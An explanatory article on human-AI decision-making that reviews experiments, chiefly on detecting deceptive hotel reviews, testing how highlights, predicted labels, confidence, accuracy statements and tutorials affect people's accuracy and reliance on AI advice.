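# How the presentation of AI explanations affects the accuracy of human decisions

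## What is compared, and how accuracy is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, doctors receive predictions of which patients will soon be back in hospital, and judges receive estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. The person usually stays in charge for legal or ethical reasons. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges may consult a score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, if they know its limitations, but that the score should not determine how severe a sentence is.

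An explanation is anything the display adds to show why the model reached its answer. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the model's reasons make no sense, so that they overrule it in those cases and trust it in the others. Researchers test this by giving different people different displays of the same kind of case and counting correct decisions.

### One review, several displays

Lai and colleagues used, among other cases, a short hotel review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", praises a gorgeous room and promises a return visit. The reader has to decide whether the review is genuine (written by a guest) or deceptive (made up for pay by somebody who never stayed there). This review is deceptive. Without any help, the reader sees the text and two buttons.

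The smallest addition is the predicted label, here "deceptive". A designer can also show the model's confidence in that label, such as 80%. Lai and colleagues did not show confidence, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed it with every recommendation in their experiments on review sentiment and law-school questions. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that the model is right on 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families both accurate and well calibrated. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for sentiment was also poorly calibrated, and they corrected its scores before showing them.

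The next type of explanation highlights words in the review, ten of them in the Chicago example. Unsigned highlights show all ten in blue, with darker shades for words that matter more. Signed highlights show "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will" in red because the model associates them with deceptive reviews, and "on", "that" and "very" in green because it associates them with genuine ones.

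The same ten words can also be presented as arguments for an answer. An Explain-Top-1 display shows only the seven red words, which are evidence for the predicted label. An Explain-Top-2 display also shows the green words, so the reader sees evidence for both answers. "Top-1" and "top-2" therefore refer to the number of answers explained. The number of features shown is a separate design choice. A display could give twenty words for one answer or three words for each of two. In a task with only two answers, signed highlights and Explain-Top-2 look nearly the same on the screen, although the terms come from different studies.

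For the law-school questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote out the argument for an answer in at most two sentences, because colouring words does little to show that two statements contradict each other. For one of the book reviews in their study, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" with a confidence of 62.7%. The display marked the most positive sentence and, because confidence was low, the most negative sentence too.

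Guidelines, unlike all of these, describe reviews in general, so the reader has to apply them to the review at hand. For example, Lai and colleagues told people that deceptive reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and that genuine ones are more specific about space and location. An accuracy statement is more general still. Lai and colleagues told people in a single sentence that the model is right about 86% of the time.

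### Where the highlighted words come from

To choose the words, a designer needs a feature attribution, a score for each part of the input. A linear model supplies one directly. Such a model gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words that occur:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xⱼ records whether word j appears in the review, wⱼ is the weight the model learned for that word, and b is a constant. If positive weights indicate deception, a review with a score above zero is labelled "deceptive". The size of a weight determines how far the word moves the score, and its sign determines the direction. Lai and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a standard model of this type, and coloured the ten words with the largest absolute weights in each review by sign. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions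 of Machine Learning Models*, had used the same kind of weights but left out the sign to avoid revealing the predicted label.

A word's weight doesn't show why the word matters. Highlighting "chicago" in red, for example, doesn't show the reader that it counts towards deception because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places in it.

Neural networks have no such list of weights to read off. The usual remedy is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain any classifier. The program takes one review, makes many copies with random words missing, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more influence to the copies that are closest to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

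L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained, L measures how badly g imitates f, π measures closeness to the original review, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ω amounts to a cap of K words. The weights of g then become the highlights.

The program repeats this separately for each answer, and the cap K does not determine how many answers it explains. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 and explained an image classifier's three most probable labels.

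LIME describes the model's behaviour only near one case, and only as well as a linear model can. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the network is strongly non-linear even there, a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of the sampled copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. So when a LIME display fails to help people, the reason may be that the highlights don't reflect what the model did, and changing their colours would not fix that.

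### The accuracy formula

Let a be the AI's accuracy on the cases in the experiment. Team accuracy is then

team accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds however people behave. For tasks with two possible answers, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides, each as a share of all decisions. In these tasks, accuracy when the AI is right is the share of right recommendations that people follow, and accuracy when it is wrong is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that they follow. With four possible answers, as in the law-school questions, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find the right answer among the other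 three.

The two terms carry very different weights. Bansal and colleagues chose 50 reviews for each sentiment task so that the AI was right on 42 and wrong on 8, which makes a = 0.84. Suppose that a new explanation raises accuracy by 2 points on the cases where the AI is right. That adds 0.84 × 2 = 1.68 points to team accuracy. If the same explanation lowers accuracy by 10.5 points where the AI is wrong, it takes away 0.16 × 10.5 = 1.68 points, and the net change is zero. With invented starting values:

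| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 95% | 97% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 50% | 39.5% |
| Team accuracy (a = 0.84) | 87.8% | 87.8% |

The explanation made people noticeably more likely to follow the AI's advice, although the bottom row alone suggests it had no effect. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can look equally effective even when one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less often.

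The balance also depends on a, which is partly the experimenter's choice, so a finding about overall accuracy at one value of a may not hold at another. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment with models that were right on 80.8% and 75.4% of held-out cases. The researchers included extra errors in the sample shown to participants to study over-reliance better, so the AI was right on only 62.5% of those cases. At a = 0.625, a gain of 2 points on the AI's correct cases offsets a loss of only 3.3 points on its errors, and the explanation in the table would lower team accuracy by about 2.7 points. (This assumes that people would treat a less accurate AI the same way, but they may not, since they can learn that it errs more often.)

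According to the formula, people using the AI are more accurate than the AI alone only if the errors they correct outnumber the correct recommendations they reject. At a = 0.84, someone who follows 95% of the correct recommendations rejects a correct one in 4.2% of all cases, so they must correct more than 26% of the AI's errors to beat it. Complementary performance also requires them to be more accurate than they are without the AI.

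How often people follow an AI's recommendations does not by itself determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if every recommendation they reject is wrong, but only 33.3% if every recommendation they reject is right.

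### What the explanation has to beat

An experiment's conclusion about AI explanations can depend on what it compares them with. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people online and asked each to judge either whether 50 people in census data had high incomes or whether 50 defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended. One group saw no AI output, another saw only a prediction, and a third saw a prediction with an explanation in the form of a short if-then rule.

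On the census data, people who saw a prediction and an explanation were significantly more accurate than people with no help (p < 0.001), and so were people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays had the same effect. The two assisted groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues remark that without the prediction-only group they would have drawn the reasonable but flawed inference that explanations improved accuracy. On the COMPAS data, no display made a significant difference.

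The smaller p-value is also not evidence that the explanation added something, because each of those values comes from comparing a group with the unaided group. Only the direct comparison (p = 0.28) tests what the explanation contributed.

Other studies also include a condition with an AI prediction but no explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) has one baseline without AI and another without explanations, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares explanations by language models with a prediction alone.

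Bansal and colleagues use a stricter baseline, which shows the AI's confidence along with its predicted label. They chose it because most models can already produce a confidence score, these scores tend to track the model's errors, and earlier work had found that showing uncertainty helped decision-makers. An explanation might improve on a bare label only because it hints at how sure the model is, which a percentage does in less space. Comparing explanations with this baseline therefore seems the right test for a designer deciding whether to add them to a working system.

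Signed highlights can reveal the AI's recommendation, since a reader who sees seven red words and three green ones can guess the label. If people are more accurate with signed highlights than with no help, part of the gain may come from the recommendation, and a comparison with unaided people cannot separate its effect from that of the highlights themselves.

Studies also differ in whether people see the AI's recommendation before deciding (a concurrent design) or only after giving a first answer, which they may then revise (a sequential design). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. The sequential design appeared in 20 and the concurrent design in 4, because some studies used both. A first answer provides a baseline for each person and shows who changed their mind, but it can also tie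 people to their initial guess. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step. Bansal and colleagues used the concurrent design, so they needed a separate group of unaided people to measure human accuracy.

### Random assignment, and differences that are not significant

Most of these experiments are between-subject, meaning that researchers randomly assign each participant to one display and compare group averages. Lai and colleagues chose this design because participants who have read a tutorial's guidelines will carry them into any later condition. Random assignment also makes the groups alike on average in skill and effort. This is not true of groups from different experiments, so Lai and colleagues compare their results with those of Lai and Tan only qualitatively.

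Comparing displays across different groups of people adds noise, because some people are better at spotting fake reviews than others. If a test finds no significant difference, the displays may be equally effective, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Lai and colleagues found no significant differences among their five kinds of tutorial and concluded that all were "similarly effective". Each group had 80 people who judged 20 reviews apiece, at about 60% accuracy. With these numbers, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is at least 3 percentage points either way, and larger after correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiment would probably have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points between tutorials. Alufaisan and colleagues planned their 50 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect, so they too could have missed a small benefit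 from the explanation.

A confidence interval is more informative than a finding of "no difference". On beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues report average accuracies of 0.89 for the confidence baseline and 0.88 for Explain-Top-1, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06 and around 100 people in each group. The 95% interval calculated from those figures for the effect of adding the explanation runs from a loss of about 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about half a point. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for those reviews and that AI, but this does not prove the two displays equal. To claim equality, researchers would have to name in advance the smallest difference that matters and then show that the whole interval lies closer to zero than that difference in both directions.

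## Showing the AI's answer and stating its accuracy

Lai and Tan measured how much the AI's answer alone improves people's accuracy, and how much adding a heatmap or a statement of the AI's accuracy improves it further. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half were deceptive reviews by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the reviews labelled 87% of the other 320 correctly.

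Other Mechanical Turk workers judged the same 320 reviews, each using one of nine displays. Eighty participants used each display and judged 20 reviews apiece, so each review received five judgments per display. Participants first practised on three reviews that came with the correct answers. They earned 5 cents per review and another 2 cents for each one they judged correctly.

### What each addition contributed

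| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and accuracy statement | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

People without help did about as well as chance. Three of the displays gave an explanation but no label, and these helped only slightly. Two of them used unsigned highlights, one in a single shade and the other, the heatmap, with darker shades for words with more weight. Both gave a statistically significant gain over no help. The third showed the most similar deceptive review and the most similar genuine one from the training data, and its gain was not significant.

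Even the small gain from highlighting may depend on the practice reviews. In one deceptive practice review, the word "my" was highlighted many times. A participant said they later looked for the same pattern and treated reviews full of "My's" and "I's" as deceptive. If others did this too, they were applying a rule from practice, and the colours only made the words easier to find. Lai and Tan concluded that people need some teaching before they can use highlights, and later experiments followed up on this idea with written guidelines.

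Showing people the predicted label raised their accuracy by 10.8 points and made them significantly more accurate than people who saw only the heatmap (p < 0.001). Also telling them that the model "has an accuracy of approximately 87%" brought their accuracy to 74.6%. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower when people saw the heatmap with the label instead of the accuracy statement, a difference within the margin of error for groups of this size.

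Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI about as often with the heatmap as with the accuracy statement. They prefer the heatmap because it pushes people less openly towards the AI's answer and so may leave them more agency, but it is hard to see what agency it preserves if people defer just as much.

The time people took also suggests that they deferred to the AI. Participants took about 11 minutes on average across the nine displays, but only 8.3 minutes with the accuracy statement, the shortest time. The label alone took longer, even though it put less text on the screen. People who knew that the AI was usually right may have read the reviews less carefully.

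No display came near complementary performance. Someone who copied every recommendation would have averaged 87% accuracy, 12.4 percentage points more than the best group.

### Random highlights

A heatmap shows which words influenced the AI's prediction, but it also makes the prediction look reasoned. To separate these effects, Lai and Tan built a second heatmap that coloured the same number of words, selected at random. It looked like an explanation but contained no information about the AI.

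With the random heatmap, people followed the AI's recommendation 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than with the label alone, so just colouring some words made people more willing to accept the answer. With the real heatmap they followed it 78.7% of the time. The further increase of 5.3 points (p < 0.001) is due to which words were coloured.

Lai and Tan take the difference as evidence that people drew useful information from the real heatmap, beyond a placebo effect. However, the real heatmap may highlight words that look like better reasons, which can persuade people to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The overall rate of agreement does not show which explanation is correct. If people were using the information to judge the AI, the real heatmap should have increased their agreement more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

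### Agreeing more or judging better

Suppose that people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. At an agreement rate of 78.7%, they accept 78.7% of the right recommendations and reject 21.3% of the wrong ones. Simple arithmetic then gives their accuracy:

0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 71.2%

People who saw the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time. People who couldn't tell good advice from bad could have come within 1.3 points of that by copying the AI on 57% of the reviews and tossing a coin for the rest.

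For any agreement rate A, the same sum becomes 0.13 + 0.74A, so each extra point of indiscriminate agreement adds 0.74 points of accuracy. The 61.9% that people achieved with the label alone would correspond to an agreement rate of 66.1%. A rise from there to 78.7% adds 9.3 points, and the heatmap's whole benefit over the label was 10.6. Most of the gain can therefore come from agreeing more often, without any better judgment of individual reviews. (The 66.1% is what the formula requires, not a rate that Lai and Tan measured.)

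Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that "blindly" following an AI more often raises expected accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, this holds whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The benefit shrinks as the AI gets worse. If the AI is right 60% of the time, an extra percentage point of indiscriminate agreement adds only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, and at 50% it adds nothing. A heatmap that works by increasing agreement would be almost useless with such an AI, even if the heatmap itself were unchanged.

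Schoeffer and colleagues also derive the range of accuracy possible at a given rate of agreement with the AI. When the AI is 87% accurate and people agree with it 78.7% of the time, their accuracy can range from 65.7%, if they accept every wrong recommendation, to 91.7%, if they accept only right ones. The observed accuracy of 72.5% is in the lower part of that range, close to the 71.2% expected from people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With the random heatmap, people agreed with the AI 73.4% of the time, so their accuracy could be at most 86.4%, just below the AI's own.

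Lai and Tan did find some sign of better judgment. People followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed the AI's label, whether alone or with an explanation or accuracy statement. The difference was significant only with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and the random heatmap (p = 0.015).

The real heatmap is not among those two, which weakens the case that people used its content to judge the AI. But the test was not very sensitive. The reported averages imply that people with the real heatmap followed about 79% of right recommendations and 74% of wrong ones. About 208 of the 1,600 judgments in that condition concerned wrong recommendations, so the margin of error on the difference between those rates is at least 6 points either way. The true difference could be zero or about 11 points.

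The result for the accuracy statement is more surprising, since a sentence about the AI's overall record contains no information about the specific review. The statement may have led people to defer to the AI when they were unsure and to keep their own answer when something in the review seemed decisive, but the experiment did not test this.

Researchers can also directly measure how well people choose when to follow the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who takes the AI's answer over their own just as often, but in the cases with the most to gain. Because both follow the AI equally often, any shortfall in people's performance comes from following it in the wrong cases. The comparison requires an estimate of what people would have answered alone, but Lai and Tan's participants saw the AI's label before giving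 any answer.

### False accuracy statements and "5 out of 10"

If people use an accuracy statement to decide how much to rely on the AI, a lower figure should make them rely on it less. Lai and Tan tested this by telling additional groups that the classifier was correct about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. The statements were false and the recommendations were the same as before, so any change in behaviour came from the stated accuracy.

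People agreed with the AI only slightly less as its stated accuracy fell. Even those told that it was approximately 50% accurate made significantly more accurate decisions than people told nothing about its accuracy. If they took that figure at face value, they had no reason to give the AI's recommendation any weight, because in a task with two answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The statement still increased their trust, much as randomly coloured words did.

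Adding an explanation to the 50% statement removed its effect. Some participants were also told that the AI "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement with the AI was about 10% lower (p < 0.001) and their accuracy about 7% lower (p = 0.003) than among participants who saw only the 50% statement. Neither differed significantly from what Lai and Tan found with no statement. If those figures are percentage points, they also fit the earlier formula, under which a 10-point drop in agreement should lower accuracy by 7.4 points.

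Lai and Tan connect this result with research on numeracy, which found that many people, including doctors, struggle to act on percentages and reason better with frequencies. The clearer wording lowered accuracy only because the statement was false. People sensibly discounted an AI they believed was guessing, when it was actually right 87% of the time. If the AI had been as poor as stated, the same caution would have done little harm. Lai and Tan tried the frequency wording only with 50% and 60%, so we don't know from this experiment whether "correct 87 out of 100 times" would work better than "87%".

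### Later tests of stated accuracy

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether the stated accuracy affects how often people agree with the AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises two of them. In a speed-dating task, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people agreed with the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, though this effect could change once they saw its actual accuracy. In a loan task, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that stated accuracy had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

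Experience with an AI may matter more than being told how accurate it is. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) reports that, in earlier work, calling a system accurate raised reliance somewhat, but less than watching it give correct recommendations. The hotel-review participants had only three practice reviews with known answers, too few to check a claim that the AI was 87% or 50% accurate. A doctor who uses the same tool for months and learns how its cases turned out has much more evidence of its accuracy.

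People also do not always follow the AI when its stated accuracy is high. In one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answer, and did not change significantly when they saw the explanation (p = 0.960). If the 76% held for these questions, always copying the AI would have raised their accuracy by another 26 percentage points. The test statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

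### Rejecting the AI's accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between people and a strong model in an experiment on lies about personal experiences. In the experiment, 373 people each judged ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation. A fictitious AI rated every statement on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on an identical slider. One group read that the AI was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and the ratings each group saw were correct at the stated rate.

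Loconte and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful on the slider than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is not the share of correct decisions, and a general tendency to rate statements as more truthful does not lower it.

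| | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the strong AI did much better than people with the weak one, but significantly worse than the strong AI alone (p < 0.001). People with the weak AI did slightly better than that AI alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The two groups received advice of different quality as well as different accuracy figures, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.57 does not measure the effect of stating the accuracy. The hotel experiment isolates that effect better because it used false accuracy statements while keeping the advice the same.

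People followed the AI only modestly more closely when its stated and actual accuracy were higher. When the AI rated a statement as a lie, participants moved the rating towards "true" by an average of 17.0 points on the 100-point scale with the strong AI and 21.8 points with the weak one. When it rated a statement as true, they moved the rating towards "lie" by an average of 2.7 points with the strong AI and 7.8 with the weak one. A 35-point difference in the AI's accuracy changed the average correction by about 5 points.

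People therefore resisted the AI's accusations of lying far more than its judgments that somebody was honest. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is partly because people assume honesty by default and know that a false accusation has bad social consequences, and partly because many overrate their ability to spot lies. Consistent with the second explanation, participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI departed more from its ratings (a correlation of 0.34).

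In the study, people also departed further from the AI's ratings when it was more confident, partly because of the scale. Someone who ignores the AI and leaves the slider at +5 is 10 points away from a rating of −5 and 50 points away from a rating of −45. But the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because people's corrections grew with the AI's confidence when it rated a statement as a lie and stayed about the same when it rated one as true. People seem to resist a confident AI rating that a statement is a lie, even when the AI is right 89% of the time.

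## Highlights that show direction, and written guidelines

Lai and Tan had suggested that teaching people would help them use highlights, and Lai and colleagues tested this in three experiments on the same hotel reviews. They taught people the signs of a deceptive review in advance and coloured the highlighted words by direction, red for deceptive and green for genuine. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting data. Each experiment had 480 participants from Mechanical Turk in six groups of 80, and each participant judged 20 reviews.

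Teaching people to detect deception may be worthwhile because a model can discover patterns that they don't know, and an explanation might pass those patterns on. The right answers in this task come from what the writers actually did, which people are poor at guessing. In a task such as recognising objects in photographs, people supply the right answers and the model learns to emulate them, so people need little help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), which reanalysed Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, also connects the gains from explanations with how badly people judged deception without them.

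### Tutorials with no help during the task

In Experiment 1, five groups took a tutorial and a sixth did not. All six then judged their reviews without help from the AI.

One tutorial consisted of six written guidelines, which Lai and colleagues paraphrased from research papers on models of deceptive reviews. The guidelines stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. Besides the rules about outside topics and spatial detail, participants read that deceptive reviews contain more emotional language, more verbs, more superlatives such as "cleanest", and more phrases like "what a lovely day". The review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" fits some of these rules well. Its writer calls the room gorgeous and thanks the hotel, but hardly mentions where anything is.

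Three other tutorials used ten example reviews. Participants first chose "genuine" or "deceptive" for each one and then saw the correct answer, the AI's label and the coloured highlights. A participant who chose "genuine" for the Chicago review learned that they were wrong and the AI was right, and saw seven red words and three green ones. A sentence below listed which words the AI associates with each answer.

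These three tutorials differed only in how a program picked the ten reviews. One picked them at random. Another used SP-LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that looks for reviews which together cover the model's most important words. It first gives every word j an overall importance

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

where Wᵢⱼ is the importance of word j in review i, or zero if the word is not among the ten highlighted there. It then looks for the ten reviews that maximise the sum of Iⱼ over all words highlighted in at least one of them. The remaining method, which Lai and colleagues designed themselves, counts a word only if it appears among the highlights of two reviews at least three places apart in the sequence. They based it on education research showing that people remember material better when they meet it again after a gap.

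The fifth tutorial showed the guidelines, then ten examples chosen for spaced repetition, and then the guidelines again. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, gives the average accuracy of each group and the share of participants who called their tutorial useful:

| Tutorial | Accuracy | Called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
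| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Only the guidelines (p = 0.018) and the random examples (p = 0.007) were significantly better than having no tutorial, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. The results supported none of Lai and colleagues' three predictions: that examples would beat guidelines, that chosen examples would beat random ones, and that the combination would do best.

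With groups of 80, the published effect size implies a margin of error of about ±3.5 points for the difference between two tutorials. After correction for all 15 comparisons among the six groups, a difference must be at least about 5 points to count as significant.

The averages nevertheless make it unlikely that careful selection of examples helps much. Both selection methods averaged about 3 points below random choice, and with a margin of error of 3.5 points, their true advantage is probably at most half a point.

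Participants' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Average accuracy was highest with random examples, which participants rated lowest. Nine out of ten participants called the combined tutorial useful, although it did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no tutorial (p = 0.10).

### Memorising words without knowing why they matter

Before the experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to take a tutorial and think aloud as they judged 20 reviews. The interviews suggest why the tutorials had so little effect.

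All eight students who had read the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of rules. One called a review deceptive "based on rule No. one and No. three, if I remembered them correctly". The four who had only the guidelines felt there were too many to remember, and students asked to have them available during the task.

Of the 12 students who had seen examples, seven relied on memorised words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words pointed to one answer or the other, and they made up reasons to help them remember. A few worked out something like the guidelines without having read them. One, for example, noticed that a review "didn't have anything specific to offer". Others formed theories that no tutorial had taught. One student thought a review wouldn't be longer than five lines because nobody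 would spend that long writing one.

The Chicago review shows why it helps to know the reasons behind a word list. One of the review's green words is "on", which the guidelines list among the words that describe where things are, as genuine guests tend to do. But this reviewer wrote "I came with very little on hand", which describes no location. A reader who has only memorised the list will count "on" in the review's favour, but one who knows the reason can disregard it, which leaves seven words against two.

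Some patterns will also fail outside the data they came from. All the reviews in this dataset are about hotels in Chicago, and naming the city may be a sign that a review is made up. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may be a specific point of comparison. A person who understands the pattern could notice this, but the model would apply the weight it had learned.

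### Colouring the words by direction

People may have failed to apply the patterns in Experiment 1 because they couldn't remember them. In Experiment 2, Lai and colleagues therefore gave help during the task as well. All 480 participants first took the tutorial with guidelines and spaced-repetition examples. They then judged 20 reviews with one of six displays, for which Lai reports these averages:

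| Display during the task | Accuracy | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.4% | – |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | −2.6 (−6.1 to 0.9) |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | +12.9 (9.4 to 16.4) |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | 72.3% | +1.6 (−1.9 to 5.1) |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | −1.8 (−5.3 to 1.7) |
| The same, with guidelines and accuracy statement | 74.0% | +3.5 (0.0 to 7.0) |
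| AI alone | 86.3% | – |

The intervals are calculated from the group sizes and the published effect size, without correction for multiple comparisons. The no-help figure also provides a check on Experiment 1, where people who took the same tutorial and then worked without help averaged 59.2%.

Unsigned highlights did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.67), and any benefit is probably smaller than 1 percentage point. Signed highlights, which showed the same words in two colours, made a large difference. People who saw them were significantly more accurate than people with unsigned highlights or no help (both p < 0.001).

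The participants had already seen ten reviews with red and green words in the tutorial. Those with unsigned highlights could have recalled the direction of familiar words such as "chicago" and worked out the rest from the guidelines. This was probably hard, because each review had ten blue words, many of which were probably new to them or, like "that" and "very", have no obvious connection with honesty. Red and green highlights showed the direction of each word, so participants who saw them did not have to remember it.

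None of the additions to signed highlights made a significant difference. Lai and colleagues conclude that signed highlights provide enough information and that "we do not gain much" from adding more. This conclusion is reasonable for the label and the guidelines, but less certain for the accuracy statement. The display with all the additions averaged 3.3 points more than signed highlights alone, and the interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.8. The experiment could have missed an improvement of 5 points, which would be half the benefit of signed highlights over no help.

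Everyone in Experiment 2, including the no-help group, had read the guidelines twice in the tutorial, so the guidelines row measures only the effect of also being able to open them while judging a review. The interviewed students had asked for this, but it did not raise accuracy. Since opening the guidelines was optional, some participants may never have done so. Experiment 1 gives a better estimate of the effect of guidelines on their own, a gain of 5.8 points for people who had no other help.

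Lai and colleagues also counted how many people beat the AI on the 20 reviews they judged. Only 2 of 480 did in Experiment 1, compared with 26 of the 320 people (8.1%) who saw signed highlights in Experiment 2 (p < 0.001). The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together might outperform the AI alone.

However, luck matters a great deal over only 20 reviews. The four groups with signed highlights averaged 71.9% accuracy. Suppose a person with that long-run accuracy makes errors independently of an AI that is right 86.3% of the time. That person will beat the AI on about 9% of sets of 20 reviews, so the observed 8.1% could occur even if nobody was better than the AI in the long run.

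### Highlights from a simple model and from BERT

The highlights in the first two experiments came from a linear model, whose weights are easy to read. In Experiment 3, Lai and colleagues compared these highlights with ones from BERT, a neural language model that takes a word's context into account. BERT labelled 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, 4.6 percentage points more than the linear model.

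They used two methods to find the words that mattered to BERT. LIME produces positive and negative weights, so its highlights were signed. The second method used attention, the numbers that determine how strongly BERT draws on each word as it processes the text. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and have no direction, so the highlights were unsigned.

Each type of highlight went to two groups, one with a tutorial of spaced-repetition examples and one without. The tutorial used examples and highlights from the same model and method as the task. There were no guidelines, because these came from research on linear models, and nobody saw a predicted label. Lai reports the following averages:

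| Source of the highlights | Colours | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy with tutorial | Called the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's weights | Red and green | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| BERT with LIME | Red and green | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| BERT with attention | One colour | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |

The tutorials improved people's accuracy overall, and all pairs of highlighting methods differed significantly (p < 0.001). BERT was more accurate than the linear model, but its explanations were less helpful. People were less accurate with LIME highlights from BERT than with highlights from the linear model, by 4.9 points without a tutorial and 7.9 points with one.

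A possible reason is that a linear model treats a word the same way everywhere. If "chicago" is red in one review, it is red in all of them, so people can apply what they learn from one review to the next. LIME fits new weights for each review, and the same word can be red in one and green in another because BERT reacts to its context. Lai also found that BERT's most important words vary more from review to review than those of simpler models. Ten practice reviews then cover less of what people will see in the task.

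The experiment does not show that simple models are always the better choice for explanations, because the two sets of coloured highlights differed in both model and method. One set used the linear model's exact weights, and the other used LIME to approximate BERT. If LIME describes BERT poorly, that may be why people struggled. Applying LIME to the linear model as well would separate the effect of the model from that of the method.

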